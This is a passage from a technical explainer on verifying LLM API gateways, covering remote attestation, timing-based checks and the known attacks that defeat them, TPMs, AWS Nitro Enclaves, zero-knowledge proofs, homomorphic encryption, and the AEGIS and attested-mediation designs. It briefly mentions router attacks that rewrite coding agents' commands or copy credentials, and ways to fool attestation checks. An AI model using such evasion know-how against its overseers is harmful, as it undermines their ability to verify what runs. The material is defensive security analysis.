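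Receipts can leak a little information about requests. A hash doesn't reveal a long, unpredictable text, but anyone who knows all of a request except one detail, such as a diagnosis, can hash the request with each guess filled in and compare the result with the receipt. Guan recommends nonces to make requests harder to guess and link. A nonce stops observers from noticing that two requests are identical, but the receipt repeats it in readable form, so anyone who obtains the whole receipt can include the nonce in each guess.

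The clinic should therefore store receipts as carefully as other patient records. Before putting a receipt in a public log, the gateway should hash it with a random value that only the gateway and the clinic know, so that outsiders can't test guesses about its contents. The log would still show how many entries the gateway made and when. If a transform receipt became public, it would also reveal which intermediaries handled the request and what kinds of changes they declared.

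## Why software alone cannot prove which code is running

A signed receipt shows which key signed a reply, but the clinic also wants to know which program holds that key. Suppose the gateway company publishes its source code, which shows that the program forwards each prompt and then erases it. If the clinic could confirm that its prompts go to that program and no other, it wouldn't have to trust the company's staff. On an ordinary server, the clinic can't confirm this by asking the gateway for a hash of its own code, because a dishonest program can return the honest program's hash.

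### The impersonation argument

Let $G$ be the published program and $k$ all the secret keys it holds. The operator writes a second program, $G'$, which uses $G$ to compute every reply but also saves a copy of each prompt. The clinic can't tell them apart, for the following reasons:

1. The clinic is remote, so everything it learns about the gateway comes from messages.
2. The operator controls the machine, so it can copy $k$ or let another program use it.
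3. $G'$ gets its replies from $G$, so it sends exactly the messages that $G$ would send.
4. Any test of those messages therefore gives the same result for both programs:

$$\Pr[\text{the clinic accepts } G'(k)] = \Pr[\text{the clinic accepts } G(k)]$$

5. If the clinic accepts, it has learned that somebody can use $k$, but not which program is using it.

The clinic can't prove which code is running by sending a nonce and asking for a hash of the nonce and the gateway's code together. The modified gateway $G'$ can compute that hash from a clean copy of $G$ on the disk. The operator, or an intruder with administrator access, can set this up without breaking encryption or forging a signature.

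Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues write in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (2026) that reliable attestation without hardware support "seems hopeless", because an operating system under an attacker's control could produce the same evidence as an honest one. Xie and colleagues write that if an operator offers no measurement customers can check, customers cannot tell it apart from one that runs an ordinary router and reads everything.

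The argument assumes that the clinic ignores how long replies take, that the operator can use every key the gateway uses, and that nobody else inspects the machine. It is also about which program is running on the machine, not whether a particular reply is correct. Each proposed solution changes one of these conditions.

### Timing the answer

Hashing a clean copy of the code takes slightly more work than hashing the code that is actually running, so a verifier that times the computation precisely might notice the difference. In software attestation, a device computes a checksum of its own memory while the verifier times it. This approach is popular for small devices that lack the space or battery power for security hardware (Sehatbakhsh 2019). SWATT was an early example.

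In 2005, Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer*, extended the method to an ordinary Intel server processor. A check has four steps:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and starts its clock.
2. A checking program on the machine reads its own instructions millions of times, in an order that depends on the nonce, and combines them into a checksum. It also mixes in the memory addresses it uses and some of the processor's settings.
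3. The verifier computes the same checksum from its own copy of the checking program. It accepts the answer only if the value is right and arrives on time.
4. The checking program then hashes the program that the verifier cares about, sends the hash and starts that program with interrupts switched off, so that no other software can take over the processor.

An attacker can't prepare the checksum in advance without knowing the nonce. The fastest attack that Seshadri and colleagues found was to run altered code while reading a clean copy elsewhere in memory. The altered code then has to correct the addresses that go into the checksum, which takes two extra instructions in each loop. These use only 0.6 processor cycles, but the delay adds up over millions of loops.

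The verifier has to ask for enough loops to make the delay visible. Let $c$ be the processor's clock speed, $o$ the extra cycles per loop, and $a$ the time an attacker could save in other ways, such as by having a faster network connection than the verifier expects. The number of loops $n$ must satisfy

$$n > \frac{c \, a}{o}$$

On the researchers' local network, $a$ was at most 0.2516 milliseconds. With a 2.8 GHz processor, $n$ had to be at least 1.17 million, and they used 2.5 million to leave a margin. The honest calculation took about 48.5 milliseconds, and cheating added about 0.54 milliseconds, or 1.1%. In two-hour tests at two places on the network, every forged answer came too late, but 5 of 60 honest answers at one of the places also came too late.

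The clinic reaches its gateway over the internet, where delays vary much more. If they vary by 20 milliseconds, the formula gives

$$n > \frac{2.8 \times 10^9 \times 0.020}{0.6} \approx 93 \text{ million}$$

At the same speed, this calculation takes about 1.8 seconds, and the machine can't do anything else in the meantime. At the rate PayPal's gateway reached in its benchmark, about 2,000 requests would queue at each instance during a single check.

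A longer calculation also solves only the problem of noise. Cheating slows the calculation by 1.1% however many loops there are, so a processor that is 1.1% faster than the clinic expects cancels the delay. Pioneer therefore requires the verifier to know the exact processor, clock speed and memory delay, and to be sure that the machine can't get help from another machine during the check. Seshadri and colleagues propose it for networks with a single administrator, who can enforce these conditions. The clinic can't enforce them, because the company it wants to check chooses the hardware and runs the network.

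The method can work where one organisation controls everything. In *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues built a Windows version and tested it on 31 identical office computers, ten network links away from the verifier. An honest answer took about 111 milliseconds. The attack added 1.7% on average, enough to distinguish forged answers from honest ones. But they concluded that overcoming the variation on long-distance networks would take a "prohibitively expensive" amount of time.

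They also showed that a laptop that normally needed 128 milliseconds to answer a challenge could return the right answer in 111 by passing it to a faster desktop. Using an equally fast machine added only about 1.5 milliseconds. A signature wouldn't reveal the substitution, since an attacker who controls the laptop also has any key in its memory.

Other attacks avoid being timed. Malicious code can remove itself before a check and return afterwards if it can detect the start of the check, has somewhere unchecked to hide, and can regain control at the end. Kovah and colleagues built such an attack, which put itself first in Windows' queue of waiting tasks and reinstalled itself as soon as the check finished. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) had already defeated SWATT and a related family of schemes on commercial sensors. One of their attacks built its malicious behaviour from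 fragments of legitimate code, and the other compressed legitimate code to make room for its own. Two of Pioneer's creators published a rebuttal, and Kovah and colleagues note that the compression attack causes a detectable delay.

The deeper weakness is that nobody can prove a checksum program is as fast as possible. An attacker who finds a faster version can use the time saved to cheat. Seshadri and colleagues found places in their own program where an extra instruction added no running time. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012) judged that software techniques "lack concrete security guarantees" and proposed small hardware changes instead.

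Even a perfect timing check wouldn't keep the clinic's prompts confidential. It would show that the right gateway was in memory during the check, but an administrator could still copy a prompt from that gateway's memory a second later.

### Putting the key out of the operator's reach

The impersonation argument also fails if the operator can't use the gateway's key with a different program. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs messages without releasing them. It stops the operator from copying the key, but $G'$ can still request signatures with the same password as $G$. To prevent this, the module has to check which program is requesting a signature, or run the program itself.

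Some hardware security modules can run programs, as the security engineer Ryan Hurst describes in a 2026 article on his blog, Unmitigated Risk. IBM's 4758, which went on sale in the late 1990s, ran its owner's code inside a casing that erased the keys if anyone opened or drilled it. Later modules from nCipher ran signing rules and similar programs that the host computer could not observe. The manufacturer is the root of trust because it vouches that a key belongs to a genuine module. A dishonest manufacturer could vouch for a fake, and anyone with permission to load code could install a program that leaks data.

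A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a cheaper chip, now often part of the main processor, that records which software a computer started with. It has registers that software can't simply overwrite. To add a measurement $w$ to a register with value $v$, the TPM replaces the value with

$$v' = h(v \,\Vert\, w)$$

At startup, the firmware measures the boot loader before running it, the boot loader measures the operating system's kernel, and so on. The final register value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order, like the hash chain in a streamed AEX receipt. An operator who starts a different kernel can get the expected value only by restarting with the right one. The TPM can sign the registers together with a nonce. It can also block the use of a key unless the registers hold particular values, which ties the key to the software that started the machine.

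The clinic then relies on the TPM's manufacturer and on the first piece of firmware, which nothing else has measured. The gateway's operator can still cheat if the approved system lets an administrator log in, because logging in doesn't change what the machine started with. An intrusion through a software flaw an hour later doesn't change it either. The clinic also needs to know which register values are good. Hurst blames the limited success of TPMs on the lack of a system for distributing those values on a large scale.

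Thomas and colleagues tried to keep checking a machine's software after startup. Their machine, which works rather like a gateway, takes emails from a restricted network, rewrites and filters them, and passes them to a more open network. A TPM covers startup. Afterwards, a Linux component checks the hash of each important program before it runs, and a separate tool repeatedly inspects the kernel for signs of tampering. Access rules allow only the intake program to receive mail from the restricted network and only the export program to send it onwards.

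All of this slowed the machine by about 1.3%. The researchers had to exclude some attacks that the available Linux and hardware mechanisms couldn't stop, and they recommend changes to both. Their design mainly targets intruders who attack through software, but a gateway operator who owns the building can also attack the hardware.

Cloud companies usually give their customers virtual TPMs, because installing a separate chip for every virtual machine isn't practical. A virtual TPM is a program that runs in the hypervisor or in a protected virtual machine. Hurst points out that it's only as trustworthy as the software that hosts it. If the hypervisor hosts it, a cloud administrator who controls the hypervisor can make the virtual TPM report any startup sequence.

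### Amazon as the root of trust

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, built a system that openly relies on its hypervisor. A customer can turn part of a rented server into a Nitro Enclave, an isolated virtual machine with no permanent storage or network access of its own. The customer's administrators can't log in to the enclave or read its memory. Operators have built gateways on these enclaves, and their main advantage for the clinic is that they keep out the gateway company's own staff.

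The enclave can request an attestation document, which lists the enclave's measurements and the time and can include a nonce and a public key. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* names the Nitro Hypervisor as the root of trust. AWS signs the documents through its own certificate authority, whose root certificate is valid for 30 years. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* shows that the same authority signs documents for NitroTPM, a TPM for ordinary AWS virtual machines.

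With an enclave on an Intel or AMD processor, the chip maker vouches for a machine that another company runs. With AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon supplies the hypervisor, runs the machines and signs the attestation documents. The gateway company can't forge one of these documents, but AWS could issue a valid one for a program that isn't in an enclave, and so could an intruder who gained control of the hypervisor or a signing key. A clinic worried about a small gateway company may be happy to rely on Amazon instead, unless Amazon is the party it wants to exclude.

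AWS can also check the evidence. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* explains that an enclave can attach its document to a request to the company's key-management service. The service compares the measurements with the customer's rules before it lets the enclave use a key, so the operator can encrypt the clinic's records with a key that works only for $G$. Hurst warns that a customer still has to trust a cloud company that both runs an enclave and verifies it, and he recommends an independent verifier. For Nitro, an independent verifier can detect a wrong measurement or a bad signature, but it still has to rely on what AWS signed.

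### Services that give their staff no way in

A company can also design a service so that its own employees have no normal way to read customers' data. In December 2025, AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* described such a design for Mantle, the software that runs models on Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several companies. Mantle has no remote login or console, so staff manage it through automated tools. It accepts only signed software updates, and NitroTPM measures the machines that process prompts. According to AWS, nobody at AWS, the customer or the model's developer can read a prompt while Mantle is handling it.

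This design is much better than a rule that forbids employees to look, because a curious or bribed engineer can't just open a session on the server and search its memory. But AWS writes the tools, approves the updates and signs the measurements, so employees who together controlled the update process could presumably add code that copies prompts. The post describes no way for customers to check Mantle's measurements, so the clinic has to trust AWS's description of the design.

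A company can also change what the service is supposed to do. In June 2026, Bedrock began offering Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only to customers who agreed to share their prompts and the models' answers with Anthropic. *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, a critique by the security research firm Securosis, reports that the terms allowed the data to be kept for 30 days and reviewed by people. AWS told customers that the data would leave its security boundary, but Anthropic's support page said that data from Bedrock stayed in the customer's AWS environment. Securosis thinks both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data where AWS stores it.

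The data sharing was an official feature, so none of this required anyone to break into Mantle. A single command could turn it on for a whole account. If the clinic reaches Bedrock through a gateway, the account belongs to the gateway company, which could accept the new terms without telling the clinic. Securosis recommends that organisations block the setting with a rule covering all their accounts, but here only the gateway company could set that rule.

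### What auditors and matching builds add

An auditor can look beyond the gateway's messages for evidence that a measurement doesn't provide. They can visit the offices, interview staff, read the source code, and check who has administrator passwords and whether former employees still have access. Certifications such as SOC 2, a common report on a company's security controls, are based on this kind of work. For one type of SOC 2 report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on a particular date. For the other, the auditor also tests a sample of records to see whether the controls worked over a period of months.

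Neither type identifies the program that handles the clinic's prompt today. The operator can install $G'$ after the auditor leaves. Surprise visits can easily miss occasional copying. If the operator copies prompts on 10 of 250 working days and an auditor visits on two days at random, the chance that either visit falls on a copying day is only about 8%. The auditor would also have to recognise $G'$. A list of the server's running programs comes from its operating system, and malicious software with enough control can hide from security tools.

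Reproducible builds let people check whether a program file was made from particular source code, but not whether a computer is running that file. A compiler turns source code into the file that a computer runs, and two compilations of the same source often differ in details such as dates or file order. In a reproducible build, the publisher fixes the compiler, the components and all such details, so anyone who repeats the process gets exactly the same file. The clinic's technical adviser can then confirm that the gateway program on offer came from the source code that experts reviewed. This exposes a release with malicious code that isn't in the public source, which an attacker with stolen publishing credentials might produce.

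It doesn't show that the operator installed that file. Let $s$ be the source code, $m$ the hash of the published program and $m'$ the hash of the program in the server's memory. The clinic needs evidence for three separate claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| $s$ does only what it should | Review of the source code |
| $\mathrm{Build}(s)$ has the hash $m$ | A reproducible build |
| $m' = m$ | Remote attestation |

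An operator can publish excellent code and run something else if the last line is missing. Without the first two, the clinic still gets a hash from attestation, but nobody has examined the program it identifies.

Companies that issue website certificates currently rely on annual audits. Hurst proposes that they run open-source software with reproducible builds on hardware that supports attestation, so that outsiders could check their systems at any time. Auditors would still be needed for matters attestation doesn't cover, such as how a company handles telephone requests and whom it hires.

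Source code is easier to review when there is less of it. Xie and colleagues kept the security-critical part of their gateway to 851 lines and planted ten violations of its security rules for two commercial coding agents to find. One found eight and the other found all ten. The pilot was small and the researchers chose the faults themselves, so the agents might do worse against a carefully disguised backdoor. Still, the results suggest that a customer without a security team could get a useful review of a small program.

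### Proofs of a correct answer

Cryptography offers a way to check a reply without knowing anything about the machine that produced it. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For a language model, the provider first publishes a commitment $C$, a kind of hash that fixes the model's weights $W$ without disclosing them. For each prompt $x$ and reply $y$, it then proves that

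$$\text{it knows } W \text{ such that } \mathrm{Com}(W) = C \text{ and } y = M_W(x)$$

where $M_W$ is the model with those weights. (If the model chooses words at random, both sides must also fix the random numbers.) A provider that substituted a cheaper model could not produce a valid proof. This is stronger than a signed receipt, because the clinic no longer has to believe the signer about which model wrote the letter, provided that $C$ really belongs to the advertised model.

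Generating such a proof is slow, because the proof system has to turn the model's billions of multiplications into equations it can check, and operations such as exponentials need special treatment. zkLLM, published in 2024 by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, though the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Later systems have probably reduced the time, but a hundredfold improvement would still leave about 9 seconds for each run, and the models that gateways sell are likely to be much larger. The provider would have to generate the proofs, because the gateway doesn't have the model's weights.

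A gateway could use the same technique to prove that it changed a request properly. An AEX transform receipt shows only that the gateway made a change. The gateway could attach a proof that the new version follows from the old one under a published rule, for example that it replaced the patient's name and altered nothing else. Applying such a rule takes far less computation than running a language model, so the proof should also take far less computation to produce.

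A proof of this kind can't show that the operator kept no copy of the prompt, because it covers only $x$, $y$ and $C$. An operator can run the right model, produce a valid proof and then save $x$ to a disk without changing any of them. Proving every instruction of the published gateway program $G$ wouldn't help either. If $G$ ends by erasing the prompt, the proof shows that the calculation included that step, but the operator could have copied the prompt before giving it to $G$.

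### Computing on encrypted prompts

Homomorphic encryption instead makes the operator's copy of the prompt useless, because the operator can't read it without the clinic's key. It lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result without having the key. In one simple scheme, multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of the original numbers. If the clinic encrypts doses of 250 and 500 milligrams, the server can multiply the ciphertexts and return a result that only the clinic can decrypt, giving 750. Fully homomorphic schemes support both addition and multiplication, which programmers can use to build or approximate any calculation, including those in a language model.

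Computing on encrypted data takes even more computation than producing a proof. Each encrypted operation adds random noise, and the server must regularly run a slow procedure to remove it before it makes the result unusable. THOR, a system that Jungho Moon and colleagues published in 2024, took about 10 minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT-base on 128 encrypted tokens. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the model zkLLM handled, and it analyses text rather than writing it. A model that writes text has to run again for each new token. Even if newer systems were a hundred times faster than THOR, one run of this small model would take about 6 seconds.

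The encryption also doesn't ensure that the server does the right calculation. A dishonest provider could run a cheaper model on the encrypted prompt, and the clinic would decrypt a plausible letter. To rule this out, the provider would have to add a proof of correct computation, which would add its own computing overhead to that of the encryption.

A gateway would lose some of its functions as well. It could still count requests and forward ciphertext to a provider able to compute on it, if the clinic left the model's name unencrypted. It could also run a data-loss filter on the encrypted prompt, but the result would be encrypted under the clinic's key, so the gateway couldn't read it to determine whether to block the request.

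## Running the gateway inside a hardware enclave

A gateway company that wants to prove what it runs can move the gateway into a hardware enclave. The modified program $G'$ from the impersonation argument then has a different measurement from the published program, and the operator can't copy the published program's keys from protected memory to $G'$. The company still has to decide how much of the gateway to put inside the enclave.

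### The whole gateway or part of it

The simplest design runs the entire gateway inside the enclave. RedPill, a commercial gateway to more than 250 models, handles every request and reply inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. RedPill lists Intel and the gateway's source code among the things customers must still trust.

That source code is hard to review because a complete gateway is a large program that changes often, and the measurement means little to the clinic unless somebody reviews each release. *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* (Nuzzo, Dodson and colleagues, 2026) points out that an enclave also can't stop a vulnerable program from leaking its own secrets. If LiteLLM ran inside an enclave, an attacker could still use the flaws that let an ordinary user run code on the server. The attack wouldn't change the measurement, because the hardware takes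 it when the host loads the program.

If the company puts only part of the gateway inside the enclave, there is less code to review, but the part outside can pass harmful values to the part inside. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a sample program for Intel SGX that has this flaw. The enclave gave the host the memory address of an encrypted session, and later accepted any address the host returned, provided it lay inside the enclave. The host could therefore get the enclave to store bytes the host had chosen, then return their address. The enclave would treat those bytes as a session and encrypt the user's data with a key the host already had. The enclave can prevent this by giving the host a session number instead of an address and looking up that number in its own table.

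Dongol also describes a similar problem with stored data. A device that issues one-time passwords keeps its counter, encrypted, on the untrusted side. The host can't read or alter the counter, but it can restore an old copy, which makes the device issue the same password twice. According to *Automated Repair of TEE Partitioning Issues via DSL-Guided and LLM-Assisted Patching* (2026), deployed enclave applications are often badly divided between trusted and untrusted code.

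Crossing the enclave boundary also takes time. Nuzzo and colleagues built a tool that divides programs automatically and can minimize either the amount of code inside the enclave or the number of crossings. For a small password program, the version with the least code inside had 635 instructions in the enclave and 53 crossings. Moving another 98 instructions inside reduced the crossings to one.

Only some of a gateway's code needs to read prompts, so it divides fairly naturally. Both designs below put the code that reads prompts in the enclave and leave the rest on the host. They differ in how much the enclave code does with a prompt.

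### How AEGIS divides the work

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues published AEGIS, a router that runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, with Amazon as the root of trust. Its enclave decrypts the customer's connection, relays requests and replies, and holds the list of permitted destinations. The host checks customers' credentials, chooses provider accounts, stores the providers' keys, and handles billing.

A referral letter passes through AEGIS as follows:

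1. The clinic's software gives the consultation note to a sidecar, a small program on the clinic's own computer. The sidecar checks the enclave and encrypts the note for it.
2. The host carries the encrypted note to the enclave, which decrypts it.
3. The enclave sends the host the clinic's gateway credential and a few labels, such as the model's name.
4. The host approves the request and replies with the name of a provider, the name of a rule for reaching it, and a provider key.
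5. The enclave looks up the address in its own list, opens an encrypted connection to the provider and sends the note unchanged.
6. The reply returns the same way, piece by piece. The enclave reports token counts, delays and whether the request succeeded, so that the host can send a bill.

The messages between host and enclave have 18 fields in total, and none of them can hold a network address or any part of the prompt or reply. The host can choose among the approved destinations but can't add one, because the list is part of the measured program. If a provider's server redirects the request, the enclave returns the redirect to the customer instead of following it. The enclave stores nothing between requests, so the host can't replace stored data with an older copy.

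Xie and colleagues left the text unchanged for several reasons. A rewritten tool call might break a coding agent, and a program that rewrites text is longer than one that copies it. Attestation is also more useful to the customer when the program can only copy, because the measurement is then evidence that the request arrived intact. If the program reshapes requests, the customer can confirm from the measurement that the reshaping code ran, but still has to work out what the provider received.

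The tradeoff is that AEGIS can't do some of a gateway's usual jobs. It doesn't translate between providers' formats, so the clinic has to write each request in the receiving provider's format. It also doesn't mask patients' names, which the clinic would have to do on its own computers.

The operator also still owns the provider accounts and holds their keys. It could send guesses through the same account and look for cached text, as another customer could. Xie and colleagues assume an honest provider, but such a provider may well let account holders view past conversations, in which case the operator could read the clinic's note there.

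### Checking before sending

Before the clinic uses AEGIS, somebody has to establish which measurement to accept:

1. The operator builds the program from source code $s$ with a fixed recipe $R$, which gives the measurement $m$. It signs a list of all three and adds the list to a public log.
2. The clinic's technical adviser, or a coding agent, reads the source code.
3. The adviser rebuilds the program and confirms that the result has the measurement $m$.
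4. The sidecar checks that the log contains the list and is consistent with the version the sidecar saw last time.
5. The sidecar stores $m$ as the only measurement it will accept, which engineers call pinning.

The clinic has to repeat this only when the enclave's program changes. The operator can update billing, account selection and everything else on the host without affecting $m$.

At the start of each session, the sidecar requests a fresh attestation from the enclave and compares the measurement with the one it stored. It also confirms that the enclave isn't in debugging mode, which would let the host look inside. If any check fails, the sidecar sends nothing.

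Some gateways take the prompt first and return a signed reply for the customer to check. The customer can detect an altered reply, but if the signature is missing or invalid, a stranger may already have the prompt. A signature that covers a whole reply also arrives too late for an agent that runs each command as it appears. AEGIS sends everything through a connection it has already checked, so the host can't alter even the first piece of a reply without causing an error.

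In Cohere's private model service, a proxy on the customer's machine also waits until the attestation passes before trusting the service's key and encrypting a request with it. Cohere runs its own models in the attested environment, so the request doesn't have to go on to another company.

The sidecar checks the enclave only once per session, but it stores the enclave's certificate. In a test with a substituted certificate, the connection failed before any request went through. The clinic also has to trust the sidecar, since a faulty one could skip the checks and send the note anyway.

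### What the confidentiality theorem says

Xie and colleagues define confidentiality as a guessing game. The host picks two prompts, $b_0$ and $b_1$, that look the same from outside: they have the same length and lead to the same timing, provider, account and token counts. The clinic secretly tosses a coin, $\beta$, and sends $b_\beta$. The host, which controls the whole machine around the enclave and can even load a different program, then guesses the coin. Its advantage is the distance between its success rate and the 50% it would get by chance:

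$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{conf}} = \left|\Pr[\beta' = \beta] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $\beta'$ is the guess. The theorem limits this advantage to the sum of five others:

$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{conf}} \le \mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{Iso}} + \mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{ExeInty}} + \mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{RA\text{-}unf}} + \mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{ch}_{\mathrm{client}}} + \mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{ch}_{\mathrm{prov}}}$$

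Each term on the right measures how well an attacker can do one particular thing:

| Term | What the attacker would have to do |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{Iso}$ | Learn something from the enclave's memory |
| $\mathrm{ExeInty}$ | Make the enclave produce output that its program wouldn't produce |
| $\mathrm{RA\text{-}unf}$ | Forge an attestation that passes the sidecar's check |
| $\mathrm{ch}_{\mathrm{client}}$ | Break the encrypted channel between the clinic and the enclave |
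| $\mathrm{ch}_{\mathrm{prov}}$ | Break the encrypted channel between the enclave and the provider |

The proof rules these out one at a time. With all five excluded, everything the host can observe is the same for both prompts, so the host can only guess between them. Each term is negligible, and so is the sum, if the hardware and the encryption work. If somebody finds a way to read the enclave's memory, the first term becomes large and the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

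The theorem also assumes that what the program inside the enclave shows the host depends on the prompt only through the permitted details, such as length. This includes error messages, logs, retries and the timing of each piece of a reply. Xie and colleagues support the assumption with tests and code review and leave a machine-checked proof to future work. The theorem therefore shows only that if the assumption holds, the host can't learn more than the permitted details without defeating the hardware or the encryption.

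The theorem does not cover two prompts of different lengths. A host that knows the clinic sends either a short repeat prescription or a long psychiatric report can tell which one the clinic sent from the size of the encrypted data.

A separate analysis checked the order of the steps with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol while assuming that its encryption is perfect. ProVerif found no attacks on the full design. The researchers then removed one check at a time. Without the link between the attestation and the enclave's key, ProVerif could no longer prove that the prompt stays secret. Without the nonce, it could still prove secrecy but could no longer rule out replays.

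### Attack tests, an audit and delays

Xie and colleagues replayed the four router attacks that Liu and colleagues had described. All four succeeded against an ordinary router, but none succeeded against AEGIS. The host has only ciphertext, so it has no readable command to rewrite or password to copy, even if the attack waits for a particular moment. Xie's team also recorded the traffic on the host during a live reply and found neither the prompt nor the reply in readable form. Their threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels, so these tests provide no evidence about either.

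A customer has to read the relay's 851 lines more closely than any other part. Of the two coding agents in the pilot audit, Codex missed two of the planted faults. One was a mismatch between a destination's server and its path, and the other let the host control the model named in the request. Both involve the host's influence over the enclave, which the design most needs to limit. Neither agent raised a false alarm on the clean version, but a test on one clean program is weak evidence of how often they would.

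By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines of code and OpenGradient's gateway, which runs entirely inside its enclave, has 10,434. Neither figure covers the whole trusted computing base. AEGIS also relies on an enclave toolkit, a base system and a compiler, which Xie and colleagues pin to specific versions so that the wider community needs to audit them only once.

To measure the enclave's overhead, the researchers also ran the same relay outside it, as an ordinary program on the host. Both versions used a simulated provider that answered immediately.

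| Size of the request | Median delay added by AEGIS | Same relay without the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 5.7 ms | 3.7 ms |
| 1 MB | 52 ms | Less than half as much |
| 4 MB | 183 ms | Less than half as much |

The delay hardly changes up to about 10 KB. Beyond that it grows, because the machine has to encrypt every byte and copy it across the enclave boundary. Somewhere between 10 and 100 KB, the enclave starts to account for most of the delay. A consultation note would fall in the first row and a set of scanned images in the last.

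Starting a session takes another 12 milliseconds. In tests with real providers, all 100 requests to each of three services succeeded, and median times ranged from 0.9 to 1.2 seconds. In streamed replies, AEGIS delayed the first token by a median of 19.5 milliseconds and had no noticeable effect on the pace of the rest.

### A contract for each request

With AEGIS, the host still decides which approved provider receives a prompt. The clinic might have a data-protection agreement with provider A and be willing to use provider B only when A is unavailable. An operator that earns more from B could falsely claim that A had failed.

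Wang and Tian put the routing decision inside the enclave as well, in a program they call an attested mediation runtime. The customer and the operator each send it rules, and it makes only calls that both sets allow. The rules arrive as data, so the operator can change a price or add a provider without changing the program's measurement.

A route $r = (p, m, \alpha, e)$ specifies the provider, the model, the provider account and the permitted network address. The customer's contract is

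$$C = (R_0, R, F, k, h_\Pi)$$

Here $R$ is the set of permitted routes, $R_0$ the routes that may come first, $F$ the permitted switches from one route to another, $k$ the maximum number of attempts, and $h_\Pi$ a hash of the agreed price list. Each switch in $F$ names the kinds of failure that justify it. The operator signs a policy in the same form, and the runtime combines the two by keeping only what both allow. Suppose the clinic and the operator set these rules:

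| Rule | Clinic | Operator | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted routes | A, B | A, B, D | A, B |
| May come first | A | A, B | A |
| Switch from A to B after | Timeout or overload | Timeout | Timeout |
| Maximum attempts | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Price list | Version 7 | Version 7 | Version 7 |

The runtime would refuse the request if the price lists differed or no permitted first route were left. The operator can only narrow what the clinic allows.

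Wang and Tian give an example with much the same rules, in which the runtime must start at A and may use B only after a temporary failure, such as a timeout:

| What happened | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | Accepted | A may come first |
| A timed out, then B succeeded | Accepted | A timeout permits the switch |
| B succeeded | Rejected | B may not come first |
| A failed permanently, then B succeeded | Rejected | This kind of failure doesn't permit the switch |
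| A timed out, then B succeeded at another address | Rejected | The address isn't the one in the contract |

A plain list of approved providers would have allowed the third and fourth cases, because both A and B are on it.

The operator still controls the network and can hold back A's packets until the runtime times out and switches to B. Wang and Tian acknowledge that such a delay can trigger a switch the contract permits, though it can't create one the contract doesn't permit. The clinic should therefore list B only if it is willing to let B receive every prompt.

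The runtime switches providers only before any of the reply has reached the customer. If provider A fails halfway through a letter, the request ends, so the clinic never gets a letter written by two models.

### The signed closing record

When a reply is complete, the runtime signs a record of the request, both sets of rules, every attempt including the failed ones, the token counts, the charge, and a hash of the full reply. The attestation includes the signing key, so the clinic knows which program produced the record. An AEX receipt from an ordinary gateway doesn't link the signing key to the code in this way.

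The clinic's software compares the hashes with its own copies of the request and reply, confirms that the attempts followed the combined rules, and recalculates the charge:

$$\text{charge} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}\, n_{\text{new}} + \pi_{\text{cached}}\, n_{\text{cached}} + \pi_{\text{out}}\, n_{\text{out}}}{10^6}$$

Here $n_{\text{new}}$ is the number of input tokens that didn't come from a cache, $n_{\text{cached}}$ the number that did, and $n_{\text{out}}$ the number of output tokens. Each $\pi$ is the agreed price for a million tokens of that kind. If a request has 10,000 input tokens, 8,000 of them cached, and 500 output tokens, at prices of \$2, \$0.20 and \$10, the charge is

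$$\frac{2 \times 2{,}000 + 0.2 \times 8{,}000 + 10 \times 500}{10^6} = \$0.0106$$

Running the gateway inside a hardware enclave prevents it from inflating the bill, but the token counts come from the provider, and the runtime can't verify them.

The host can withhold the record, and the clinic then can't confirm that the reply is complete. The pieces that have arrived are still genuine, because the encrypted channel protects each one. A doctor can start reading the letter immediately but should wait for the record before sending it.

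The records also reveal more to the host than AEGIS does. They list the attempts and the charge, and their hashes are vulnerable to the same guessing attacks as those in AEX receipts.

Wang and Tian's design handles provider keys more cautiously than AEGIS does. The owner of a provider account encrypts its key for the enclave, so the host can pass the key on but can't read it. If the clinic has its own provider account, the gateway company therefore can't use it to test for cached text or look up old conversations. The enclave keeps the keys only in memory, so after a restart the account owners have to check the new enclave and upload their keys again.

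Most of the speed measurements come from a single Apple computer with no enclave. The complete mechanism added 0.44 milliseconds to a plain gateway's delay at the 95th percentile when requests came one at a time. With 32 at once, it raised that delay from 2.7 to 4.2 milliseconds. Its highest throughput was about 10,650 requests a second, 79% of the plain gateway's. Checking the closing record took less than 0.4 milliseconds in 95% of cases. The contracts, signatures and encryption therefore take little time, but these measurements leave out the time spent moving data in and out of an enclave, which accounted for most of AEGIS's delay for large requests.

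In a small trial on real enclave hardware, Wang and Tian sent 30 streaming requests through a Nitro Enclave to a live provider, and all 30 finished with a valid record. Even if those requests were typical, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. Each contract allowed only one route, so the trial never used the fallback rules. Wang and Tian tested those rules separately, with simulated providers. In one test, they deleted the failed first attempt from a record to hide that the gateway had switched routes, and the client's software rejected the record.

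### Masking private details inside the enclave

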